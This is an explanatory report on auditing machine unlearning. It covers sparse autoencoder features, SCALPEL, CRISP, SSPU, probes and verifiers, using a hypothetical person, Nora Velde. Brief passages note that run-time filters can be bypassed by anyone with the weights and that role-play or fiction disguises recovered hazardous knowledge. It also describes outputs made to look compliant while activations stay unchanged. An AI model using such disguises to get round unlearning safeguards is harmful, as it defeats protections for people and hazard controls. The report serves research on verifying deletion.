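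Small dictionaries can also miss information completely. When Leask and colleagues added certain features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, the smaller SAE's reconstructions improved, so those features had captured information the smaller one lacked. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. That is sensible advice for exploring a model, but an audit needs a standard that both the company and Velde can accept, and they may prefer different dictionaries.

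### Different seeds, different features

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features because each starts from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets those weights. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

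Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear and accurate descriptions, so they weren't just noise.

Features were more stable in a smaller dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on more text reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

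A feature for Velde may well be unstable. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. A rare surname that the model processes as "Vel" and "de" fits that pattern.

An older SAE design, like the one Hatua and colleagues used, was much more repeatable. Only 0.3% of its features were unstable at a similar level of sparsity. But it explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations instead of 89%, so an auditor who chooses it leaves more of the model's activity unexamined.

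It isn't even clear when two features count as the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or always be active together but have perpendicular directions. Suppose one SAE has a single Velde feature, and another splits it into two features that have the same direction as the original but respond to different texts. If one carries 80% of the original's activity (measured by squared strength) and the other 20%, the larger feature's activity has a similarity of √0.8 (about 0.89) to the original's, and the smaller's has √0.2 (about 0.45). An auditor who required a similarity of 0.7 would accept the smaller feature as Velde's by its direction and reject it by its activity.

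*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so equal performance is not enough reason to trust SAEs. A convincing description is not enough reason to trust a feature either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had never learned anything from text. Some features still scored highly for their descriptions, although few reappeared when the seed changed. A feature that someone can plausibly label "Nora Velde" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned about her.

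### How an auditor's choices change the verdict

An auditor has to choose a dictionary, a layer and a threshold below which a feature counts as silent. Suppose a company's unlearning removes Velde from ordinary texts but leaves the court texts untouched. The auditor checks the Velde feature on a court text:

| Dictionary | Reading of the Velde feature | Verdict with a threshold of 0.1 | Verdict with a threshold of 0.5 |
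|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | Information remains | Information remains |
| Partial absorption | 0.22 | Information remains | Erased |
| Full absorption | 0 | Erased | Erased |

The model is the same in every row, and the verdict "erased" is wrong each time. Lowering the threshold detects the partial case but also causes more false alarms, and no threshold detects the last case.

What an auditor concludes can also depend on which layer they read. An auditor who reads features at Velde's name in a late layer may find nothing because the model has already moved the relevant facts to the end of the prompt, as it did with first letters.

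These choices let a company select a favourable result. Hatua and colleagues' design of five dictionary sizes and 16 layers yields 80 SAEs for Llama alone. If each had a 5% chance of missing information that remained, and the misses were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one SAE missed it. The true chance is probably lower, because the SAEs all examine the same model and their misses would not be independent. If a model instead had to pass all 80 SAEs, and each had a 5% false alarm rate, a model that had truly unlearned Velde would fail 98% of the time, again assuming independence.

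A regulator could make the company commit to its choices before unlearning. That would prevent it from picking the best result afterwards, but another feature might still have absorbed Velde's feature in the dictionary it committed to. Using entity cells doesn't require a dictionary, but an auditor still has to choose a threshold for them.

### Nested dictionaries and pooled features

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary needs the general feature to reconstruct "short", so training favors keeping that feature active on the word.

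With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It also used only one feature per letter on average, while the standard SAE split each letter across three. The drawbacks were modest, as it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting still leaves some faults. *Feature Hedging* reports that the small inner dictionaries mix correlated concepts more, and that adjusting the weight of each level improves the balance without eliminating either problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that the design greatly reduces splitting and absorption but that faults remain.

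Nesting may also do little for someone as obscure as Velde, because it protects a general feature only from narrower features in other levels. The inner levels mostly hold common concepts, so "Velde" and "Velde in court" would probably both be in the outermost level, where nothing in training stops one from absorbing the other.

To reduce instability across seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the dictionary was much more stable than a standard SAE and explained nearly as much variance. But selecting for stability tends to discard rare features tied to particular strings of letters, which could easily include a feature for Velde's name.

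### Testing groups of features

An auditor could instead test a group of features together. In the court example, watching both the Velde feature and the merged feature would reveal the remaining information. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It found that information about a word's part of speech sits in groups of features, some compact and others broad, rather than in one feature per category.

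Groups of features may also be more repeatable than single features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from SAEs trained with different seeds together cover much the same region of the model's activation space, even though the individual features differ. Two auditors with different SAEs might therefore agree on the activity in a region even if they disagree about individual features in it.

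It is hard to know which features belong to the group, because the set can change with small differences in wording. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and checked which features were active on the noun. Many of the original features were no longer active, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should keep them active. A group chosen from texts that say "Nora Velde" might likewise miss part of the activity on "the retired botanist Nora Velde".

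In some SAEs this is unavoidable. If an SAE allows exactly 64 active features, a new one can become active only if another switches off. Velde's feature could then switch off just because a sentence mentions more things.

A larger group of features is less likely to miss some of the person's information, but it also includes more features that are shared with other people. Those shared features should stay active after successful unlearning, so the auditor has to compare the group's activity with its activity in a reference model retrained without that person's data, not with zero.

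An auditor could avoid choosing a dictionary by training a linear probe instead. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, linear probes identified first letters better than any SAE feature did. The auditor would still have to choose a layer and collect enough labelled texts about Velde, which is hard for someone who appears in only a few documents.

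## Can person-specific features remove one person's data without harming the rest?

To remove Nora Velde's data without harming the rest, a company needs features that activate strongly on text about her and weakly on text about everyone else. If the features also activate strongly on text about other botanists, suppressing them will damage what the model knows about those people. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) argues that ordinary SAE training is badly suited to finding such features and proposes an alternative called SCALPEL.

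### Why ordinary training overlooks one person

An SAE learns by reconstructing activations, so it gains most from features that account for large variations in them. Zehavi and colleagues treat each activation as a sum of parts, one for each concept, and call the average squared length of a part its energy. If the parts are uncorrelated, and so are the errors in reconstructing them, the reconstruction loss is

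L = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

E_j is the energy of concept j, and C_j is the share of that energy the SAE captures. Suppose the concept "biography" has an energy of 300 and "Nora Velde" has an energy of 1. A perfect Velde feature lowers the loss by 1. Capturing one more percentage point of "biography" lowers it by 3, so training favours that, even if the Velde concept determines every answer the model gives about her. A larger dictionary has more room for small concepts, but training still captures them last.

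To measure the gap, Zehavi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on TOFU's invented authors and recorded activations four layers from the end. They first found the three directions along which activations varied most on background text (text about the retained authors and general wiki text). The variance along these directions totaled 3,787,695. They then removed those directions from the activations for the authors to be forgotten and found the three strongest directions in what was left. The variance along these totaled only 11,517, about 329 times less.

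Part of this gap comes from the method, since removing the strongest background directions inevitably leaves weaker ones. But Zehavi and colleagues report that the gap is far larger than the one for a random split of the same data. They also stress that their formula describes an incentive and does not prove that an SAE cannot learn a feature for one person.

The gap is probably wider for Velde than for a TOFU author, because energy is an average over all the SAE's training text and she hardly appears in it.

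### Training features to tell people apart

SCALPEL adds a second goal to SAE training. Text about the same person should produce similar codes, whatever its wording, and those codes should differ from the codes for background text.

This method requires many texts about each person. Zehavi and colleagues rewrote the material on each target author with 16 templates, including biographies, paraphrases and multi-step questions. They then translated the results into French, Spanish or German and back, keeping names, dates, titles and relationships the same. For Velde, one version might be an interview and another an encyclopedia entry, both including the fact that she lives in Ghent. This produced 13,000 passages about the target authors, so a company using the method would have to write a great deal about Velde to remove her data from its model.

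For each token in these texts, training tries to lower a contrastive loss:

ℓ = −log( A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) )

A⁺ is the sum of e^(similarity/τ) over other tokens from texts about the same person, and A⁻ is the same sum over background tokens. Similarity is 1 if two codes use the same features in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no features. The temperature τ sets how much differences in similarity affect the sums.

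Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is one token of each kind. A token about Velde has a similarity of 0.9 to another token about her and 0.8 to a token about a different botanist. The loss is 0.60. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18.

The full version of SCALPEL also divides the code into two blocks. One holds what people's texts have in common, such as the question-and-answer format, and the other holds what sets the targets apart. Only features in the second block are candidates for removal. Zehavi and colleagues rank them by a selectivity score:

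s = μ(target) / (μ + ε)

Here μ is a feature's average strength multiplied by the length of its direction, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that averages 0.49 on texts about Velde and 0.02 on background text scores about 24.5. This score compares activations, while the selectivity that Hatua and colleagues measured compares increases in the model's loss, so the two are not comparable.

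A feature can score highly without being specific to one person. The background includes retained authors but no other target authors, so a feature that responds equally to every target can score highly for each of them. Zehavi and colleagues found that several target authors shared features. If the company handles Velde's request together with nine others, the feature attributed to her may be one shared by the group.

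### Subtracting a feature

SCALPEL acts while the model is running. The SAE reads the activation h at one layer, and the software subtracts what the selected features contribute:

h̃ = h − α Σ z_q d_q

z_q is a feature's strength, d_q is its direction and α sets the strength of the intervention. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The earlier toy example had an activation of (3.0, 1.0) and a Velde feature with a strength of 2.9. With α at 1, the subtraction gives (0.1, 1.0). Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would give (0, 0.9), which also weakens botany slightly. In their experiments, Zehavi and colleagues found that this kind of replacement harmed the model even before they removed any feature.

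With α at 2, the first number becomes −2.8, which goes beyond cancelling the feature and pushes the activation in the opposite direction. They tried values of α up to 32 when searching for good settings.

Older results suggest that setting a feature to zero may not remove the knowledge associated with it. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a feature for evolution and natural selection in Google's first Gemma 2B model, using a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to about −20 made the model just as confident in a wrong answer. An auditor who concluded from the zeroed feature that the knowledge was gone would have been wrong.

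In that model, subtracting a random direction whenever the chosen features were active worked about as well as subtracting the features' own directions. The features seem to have mainly detected the topic, and any large enough disturbance then spoiled the answer. But in the newer Gemma 2 2B, random directions worked much less well.

Zehavi and colleagues prove a limit on how much their subtraction disturbs other text. If every selected feature scores at least s_min, the average change to a background activation is at most

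(α / s_min) × Σ μ(target)

If Velde's features have a total strength of 10 on her texts and each scores at least 20, the average change to background text is at most 0.5 when α is 1 and at most 4 when α is 8. But even when the average is low, the change can be large for the few people who most resemble her, such as another moss expert in Ghent. The limit also covers only activations, and a small change in an activation can still alter an answer.

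### Results on invented authors

Zehavi and colleagues compared SCALPEL with two established methods that change the model's weights. Gradient Difference trains the model to make correct answers about the targets less likely while continuing to train it on retained data. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to shift its activations on target text in a random direction while keeping those on retained text close to their original values.

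To tune each method, they calculated a margin, which is the average probability of the correct answer on two sets of questions outside the forget set minus the probability of the correct answer on questions about the targets. The table shows each method's best margin and the average selectivity of the five highest-scoring features per author in Qwen.

| Method | Selectivity | Margin, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Margin, Llama 3.2 1B | Margin, Gemma 2 2B |
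|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 1.9 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| SAE with contrastive loss | 4.0 | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| Full SCALPEL | 24.5 | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | – | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| Gradient Difference | – | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |

SCALPEL hardly works without the contrastive loss, but with it the method is competitive with RMU and Gradient Difference. It was also competitive with both in the main benchmark, which repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

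The gain in selectivity from 4.0 to 24.5 is harder to interpret, because the margins barely changed. Perhaps the margin is too coarse to separate methods that all do well, or perhaps extra selectivity matters little beyond a certain point. A separate test partly supports the selectivity score. When Zehavi and colleagues suppressed single features for ten authors, features with higher scores generally did less damage for the same amount of forgetting, with some exceptions.

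### Filters that leave the weights alone

SCALPEL is a run-time filter, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Hatua and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their method also leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

A filter for one person also requires the company to keep the SAE and the selected directions for as long as it runs the model. Together, these can be used to recognise text about Velde, so the CNIL's reservations about keeping a blacklist of people who have complained could apply here too.

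Filters can avoid this by targeting a type of data instead of a person. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on emails from the energy company Enron and then prompted it for named people's email addresses. It gave the right address for 5.15% of 13,200 prompts. Zeroing the 100 SAE features most active on email addresses lowered this to 3.72%, and zeroing 2,000 lowered it to 0.01%, or about one prompt. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only from 58.52% to 58.05%. Another version, which pushed selected features away from email addresses instead of zeroing them, stopped all the leaks, and accuracy was 58.19%.

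Frikha and colleagues conclude that changing SAE features works better than changing the numbers in the activation directly. When they zeroed 2,000 of those numbers without an SAE, accuracy fell to 55.40%. But an activation in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so this removed most of it, whereas the SAE had 65,536 features to choose from. With the pushing method, the SAE had almost no advantage. The version without an SAE leaked 0.03% of addresses and had an accuracy of 58.07%.

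Their features would protect Velde's address along with everyone else's. They might also stop the model from giving out addresses that people want it to share, such as a public library's. The benchmarks would not reveal that loss, because they test general knowledge, science and physical reasoning.

### Making a name unfamiliar

Yamashita and colleagues change the model's weights, so there is no filter to switch off. They want the model to process a real person's name as it would an invented one, and they use the "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues discovered.

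In each layer, they select features that are active on known names more than 40 percentage points more often than on unknown names, and features with the opposite pattern. They then give the model just the person's name and adjust the weights to lower this loss, using one layer at a time:

L = Σ_known max(z + 1, 0) + Σ_unknown max(−z + 1, 0)

Here z is the encoder's value at the last token of the name, before ReLU. A "known" feature at 2.9 adds 3.9 to the loss, and adds nothing once it falls to −1. An "unknown" feature at −0.5 adds 1.5, and adds nothing once it reaches 1. Training therefore has a natural end, when these terms reach zero. Gradient ascent, an older method that makes the target text less and less likely, has no such end and can ruin the model if it runs too long.

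They tested the method on 100 of the celebrities in RWKU and stopped training before accuracy on related subjects fell by more than 10%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 80.7 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 60.4 |
| Direct questions | 80.3 | 37.9 | 77.4 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial prompts | 82.4 | 56.3 | 78.2 | 62.6 |
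| All questions about the person | 81.1 | 46.8 | 80.1 | 57.1 |
| Related subjects | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The next-best methods reached 56.9% on Llama and 71.6% on Gemma. Damage to closely related knowledge was small, but accuracy on general trivia fell by about three points in both models.

For someone who wants to be forgotten, though, a model that still answers around half the questions is a poor result, and adversarial prompts recovered more than direct questions did. The method may also have little to change in Velde's case, because her name, unlike a celebrity's, may hardly activate the "known" features.

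Yamashita and colleagues also examined what gradient ascent leaves inside a model. They applied it to Llama until the model answered no questions about the person correctly, up to a limit of 200 rounds. They then took the activation at the last token of the person's name and used the model's vocabulary table to find the 50 tokens it most strongly suggested. Gradient ascent barely changed the share of these tokens that came from passages about the person, so the model had stopped giving the answers while its activations still mapped to related words. The team's own method lowered the share substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

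This check is more independent than reading the "known" features again, because it does not use an SAE. But it uses the last token of the name, where the training acted, so it reveals little about questions that describe the person without naming them. The model may also have stopped retrieving facts that it still stores, as in Ferrando and colleagues' test with a basketball player.

### Using features to guide changes to the weights

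Other methods use features to guide permanent changes to a model, but researchers have mostly tested them on dangerous topics instead of people. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model should score about 25% if all of that knowledge has been removed.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) argue in *CRISP* that anyone with access to the weights can bypass a run-time filter. They select SAE features that are active more often and more strongly on target text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tune the model to reduce those features' activations on the target text while keeping the model's activations on the harmless text close to the original. Another loss term helps the model keep writing fluently.

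In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.29% to 30.93% and on ordinary biology questions from 76.81% to 74.13%. RMU lowered hazardous biology accuracy less, to 34.54%, and ordinary biology accuracy more, to 67.75%. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU lowered hazardous biology accuracy slightly more than CRISP did, but it again did more harm to ordinary biology accuracy. CRISP also reduced Llama's fluency on related subjects from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

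*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPU, a method that uses features to guide unlearning. It trains the model to move activations on target text into directions that have little to do with the topic, and penalises weight changes that do not lie along the topic's directions. In Gemma 2 2B, SSPU lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 37.59% to 23.91%, compared with 27.13% for RMU. SSPU reduced general-knowledge accuracy only from 56.83% to 55.55%.

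Wang and colleagues also tried a run-time filter based on a single cybersecurity feature. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 29.94%, but general-knowledge accuracy fell to 35.79% and the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. When they disguised the hazardous questions, for example as role-play or fiction, accuracy rose to between 33% and 42% with the filter but stayed at or below 25% with SSPU. These results count more against this filter than against filters in general, because it adds the same direction to every activation, whereas SCALPEL subtracts a feature only when it is active.

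It is uncertain whether CRISP or SSPU would work as well on one person. Zehavi and colleagues argue that constraining weight changes with feature directions suits broad topics that a model represents separately, but that TOFU's target authors overlap heavily with the retained ones. For example, a model probably represents computer viruses and cookery quite differently, but it may represent two Belgian botanists in much the same way.

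If fine-tuning stops a feature from activating, that is also poor evidence that the data was removed, because the information may only have moved into directions that the SAE does not measure.

### Important features that are not selective

Removing features that affect the target knowledge can also harm the rest of what a model does. Seo and Kim (2026) showed this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

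At each of three layers, they picked the 64 features most active on cybersecurity text compared with general text. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink its activations along those features' directions. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random directions and with 64 randomly chosen SAE features. These are the results at one of the stronger settings:

| Directions suppressed | Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity | General-knowledge accuracy |
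|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03% | 64.61% |
| Random directions | 32.36% | 62.19% |
| Random SAE features | 30.23% | 61.69% |
| Selected features | 26.82% | 60.34% |

Suppressing the selected features lowered accuracy on the target questions the most, but it also did the most damage to general knowledge. Suppressing random directions instead produced a drop about two-thirds as large on the target questions. When Seo and Kim compared two settings with almost equal general knowledge, suppressing the selected features lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points more than suppressing random directions, a difference that could have been due to chance.

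Some of the apparent forgetting occurred because the model was broken. At the setting in the table, it gave empty replies to 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts when the features were suppressed, and to 90 when random directions were suppressed instead.

Seo and Kim explain how a feature can look specific to one person when its direction isn't. Suppose activations have a value of 1 along a feature's direction on texts about Velde and −3 on texts about another botanist. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the feature's activation is 1 for Velde and 0 for the other botanist. But their training penalises the square of the value along the direction, which is 1 for Velde and 9 for the other botanist, so the penalty is nine times as large for the wrong person.

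LLaDA showed the same mismatch. In the early and middle stages of text generation, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text, but activations on general text extended further along those features' directions. SCALPEL avoids this problem because it doesn't change the activation when the feature is zero.

The most relevant features also changed as the model wrote. Two selections from the same stage overlapped by about 0.5, calculated as in Hatua and colleagues' measure, but selections from an early and a late stage overlapped by only 0.14 to 0.26. Matching the suppressed features to the current stage gave no clear benefit, but an auditor of a diffusion model would still have to decide which stage to examine.

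### What the researchers say about deletion

None of these researchers claims to have proved that a model no longer contains someone's data. Most of them state explicit limits.

| Source | What the method changes | Tested on | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zehavi and colleagues | Activations at run time | Invented authors | Not certified deletion. The information may persist in other layers or return if someone disables the filter |
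| Farrell and colleagues | Activations at run time | Hazardous biology | The original knowledge is still in the weights |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Weights | Celebrities | Some knowledge remains, and unknown names only approximate a model trained without the person |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Weights | Mainly hazardous topics | No guarantee of complete removal. Traces may persist across the model |
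| Wang and colleagues | Weights | Hazardous cybersecurity | No formal guarantee of compliance with legal privacy standards |
| Seo and Kim | Weights | Hazardous cybersecurity | The test does not directly validate the erasure of personal data or establish a privacy guarantee |

Zehavi and colleagues also point to a practical problem with repeated requests. If Velde asks for erasure in March and someone else asks in April, the company must either retrain SCALPEL on both people's data or add a second filter, and every added filter slows the model. Retraining requires the company to keep the texts about Velde, or recreate them each time another person asks to be forgotten.

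## Do internal tests find retained data that output tests miss?

Several research teams in 2026 ran output tests and internal tests on the same unlearned models, and the internal tests often flagged models that had passed the output tests. Similarly, in Yamashita and colleagues' celebrity experiment, a model stopped answering questions about a person while its activations still pointed to related words. But a flag is evidence of retained data only if a model that never had the data would not also be flagged, and not every team checked this. Most of the teams worked with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times.

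### Linear probes

In an image classifier, most of the network turns a picture into an activation, and a small last layer turns the activation into a label such as "airplane". An unlearning method can change only the last layer and still stop the model from answering "airplane".

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used linear probes to examine the activations just before the last layer. They froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on labelled pictures from every class, including the forgotten one. If the new layer correctly classifies pictures from the forgotten class, the activations still separate that class from the others.

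One method tested, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the data to be kept and disagree with it on the data to be forgotten. After SCRUB was used to remove one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the model's accuracy on that class was 0.00%, but a linear probe on its internal features reached 74.79%.

A probe on the retrained reference model's activations reached 77.35% accuracy even though that model had never seen the class, because features learned from other pictures also help to separate new ones. The unlearned model's probe accuracy therefore suggests that it kept something only if it is higher than the retrained model's.

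| Forgotten classes | SCRUB's own accuracy | Probe, SCRUB | Probe, retrained model | Probe, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 0.00% | 74.79% | 77.35% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 0.00% | 78.23% | 67.33% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 0.20% | 72.40% | 85.20% | 75.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 0.32% | 66.92% | 60.94% | 75.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 1.20% | 56.00% | 46.40% | 60.80% |
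| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 5.48% | 56.90% | 30.36% | 66.08% |

SCRUB's probe accuracy exceeds the reference in four of the six settings, by as much as 26.5 percentage points, and output accuracy would have revealed little of this gap. In the other two settings, the probe provides no evidence that SCRUB left anything behind. A cruder method, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten pictures, did worse. Its probe accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class was 92.49%, nearly the same as the original model's.

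Gao and colleagues then applied SCRUB to only the last layer. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, although the weights in all earlier layers were unchanged. A model can therefore score zero on the output test even when its activations before the last layer are the same as they were before unlearning.

The proposed remedy ties each class's weights in the last layer to that class's average activation, so that the two can't diverge. With this change, SCRUB's probe accuracy on the single CIFAR-10 class fell to 60.68%, but the model's own accuracy on the class rose from zero to 33.78%. An auditor would therefore choose ordinary SCRUB based on outputs but the new version based on probes. The new version isn't clearly better when compared with retraining either, since its probe accuracy is well below the 77.35% for a model retrained without the data.

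### Distance from the retrained reference

Instead of trying to read a class out of the activations, an auditor can check whether they resemble those of retrained models.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers without one class and compared other models with them. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of pictures and compares that pattern between two models. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On pictures of the forgotten class, the average score against the ten was 0.800 for another retrained model, 0.580 for the original model and 0.517 for the model unlearned with SCRUB. The SCRUB model's accuracy on the forgotten class was zero, yet its pattern of similarities was less like a retrained model's than the original model's had been. SCRUB had still moved the average activation for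 the class in almost the same direction as retraining did (0.925, where 1 is an exact match).

A low alignment score does not necessarily mean that a model has retained data, though. A method called UNSIR scored 0.017, probably because it had badly damaged the model, whose accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 27.55%. Yong and colleagues also treat a model outside the range of the retrained models as inconsistent with retraining, but they do not take falling inside that range as proof that a model has forgotten.

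Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, wanted a measure that works record by record, because erasure requests concern particular people. Their metric M₂ uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction:

M₂ = mean similarity on the forget set − median similarity on the retain set

Both similarities compare the unlearned and retrained models' activations for the same record. If the forgotten records average 0.985 and the median retained record scores 0.990, M₂ is −0.005. The unlearned model then matches the retrained model less closely on forgotten records than on retained ones, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a residue of memorisation.

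The study tested four unlearning methods, including SCRUB, on ten tables of data such as incomes and medical records, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the rows. All four methods passed the output tests on average. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and fraction removed, and significantly so in 10.

But these gaps were all smaller than 0.005, and the result depends heavily on the baseline and the training setup. On a simpler statistical test, all 12 gaps were significant with the median as the baseline, but switching to the mean left only 3 significant and changed the sign of 5. The main experiments also used all the training data in every step. When Cosma and Finke trained in small batches, as developers of large models do, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods. The metric also requires the original and retrained models to start from the same random weights. These limitations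 make the metric a fragile basis for a finding about one person, and Cosma and Finke recommend it for audits rather than individual requests.

### Faces and clinical notes

Their other main metric, M₄, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, the auditor finds the retained record with the most similar activation, then does the same for every retained record. The forgotten record's score is the share of retained records that are no more similar to their closest match than it is to its own. For example, if a forgotten photograph has a similarity of 0.97 to its closest match, and 94% of retained photographs have a similarity of 0.97 or less to theirs, the forgotten photograph scores 0.94.

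A record that the model treats like any other should score about 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret higher scores as a sign of memorisation and lower scores as a sign that unlearning has pushed the record too far away.

They tried this on 4,324 photographs of 158 people, with a network trained only to classify gender. The forget sets contained every photograph of the selected people, so this experiment resembles an erasure request more closely than their others do.

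| Model | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.941 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.728 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.868 | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.747 |
| SCRUB | 0.235 | 0.590 | 0.649 |

Cosma and Finke conclude that the network had memorised identities and that no method brought the score back to 0.50. The evidence for this is thin because they ran each condition five times, too few for any result to reach significance on their test, and SCRUB's score of 0.590 had a standard deviation of 0.205.

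The larger problem is that the face results include no M₄ score for a retrained model. Cosma and Finke compared the networks with retrained ones using M₂, but the scores were close to zero and varied widely. In the main experiments on tabular data, retrained models had much the same M₄ scores as unlearned ones, and Cosma and Finke attributed the departures from 0.50 to the shape of each dataset. The same could be true of the faces, perhaps because the selected people look like many others in the collection.

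On clinical notes, a medical language model scored 0.537, 0.521 and 0.501 before any unlearning. Either it had barely memorised the notes, or it had memorised them in a way that doesn't affect the distances the metric uses. A score near 0.50 after unlearning would therefore not be evidence that the notes had been removed, just as a negative membership test is not evidence of removal if the test could not detect the record beforehand.

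M₄ is also noisy for small requests. In the tabular experiments, when a forget set had 12 records or fewer, the score varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.112 depending only on which records were chosen. Velde may well have fewer than 12 records.

### A verifier based on change

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that a company can make its model's outputs look compliant while leaving the activations behind them unchanged. Such models passed output tests, including LiRA, about 97% of the time.

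Their own verifier compares the original model's activations with the unlearned model's. The auditor must be able to run both models and read their activations, but does not need the weights or the training records. For each forgotten picture, the verifier measures four kinds of change:

- how far the set of active and strongest units has changed;
- how far the whole activation has turned, by cosine distance;
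- how many of the picture's nearest neighbours among some reference pictures have changed;
- how far the picture has dropped in a ranking of how closely pictures sit to others with the same label.

For the third measure, suppose a picture's five nearest neighbours were A, B, C, D and E, and are now A, B, F, G and H. Two of the eight pictures appear in both lists, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Any further training changes activations slightly, so the auditor takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained pictures as controls. When the request concerns individual pictures, the controls come from the same classes as the forgotten pictures. For each measure, the auditor subtracts the controls' average from the forgotten pictures' average.

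A permutation test then checks whether the differences could be due to chance. The auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" among the pictures many times and recalculates the differences each time to see how large they get when the labels are random. The auditor then expresses each real difference in standard deviations of the shuffled ones. The verifier uses the second largest of the four results, so at least two measures must show a large difference. If the results are 4.1, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, it uses 3.0, and accepts the unlearning if 3.0 exceeds nearly all the second-largest results from the shuffles.

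Zhou and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two collections of ordinary pictures and one of faces. The verifier was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class or one person's identity, and 94.9% of the time when it covered scattered individual pictures. It rejected more than 99% of the models whose outputs only looked compliant. Without the controls, accuracy in a smaller test fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual pictures.

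### Detecting a change and showing an erasure

In those figures, the verifier counts as right if it accepts a model on which somebody actually ran an unlearning method, regardless of which method it was or what it left behind. Accepting a model unlearned with SCRUB is therefore as much a success as accepting one that was fully retrained.

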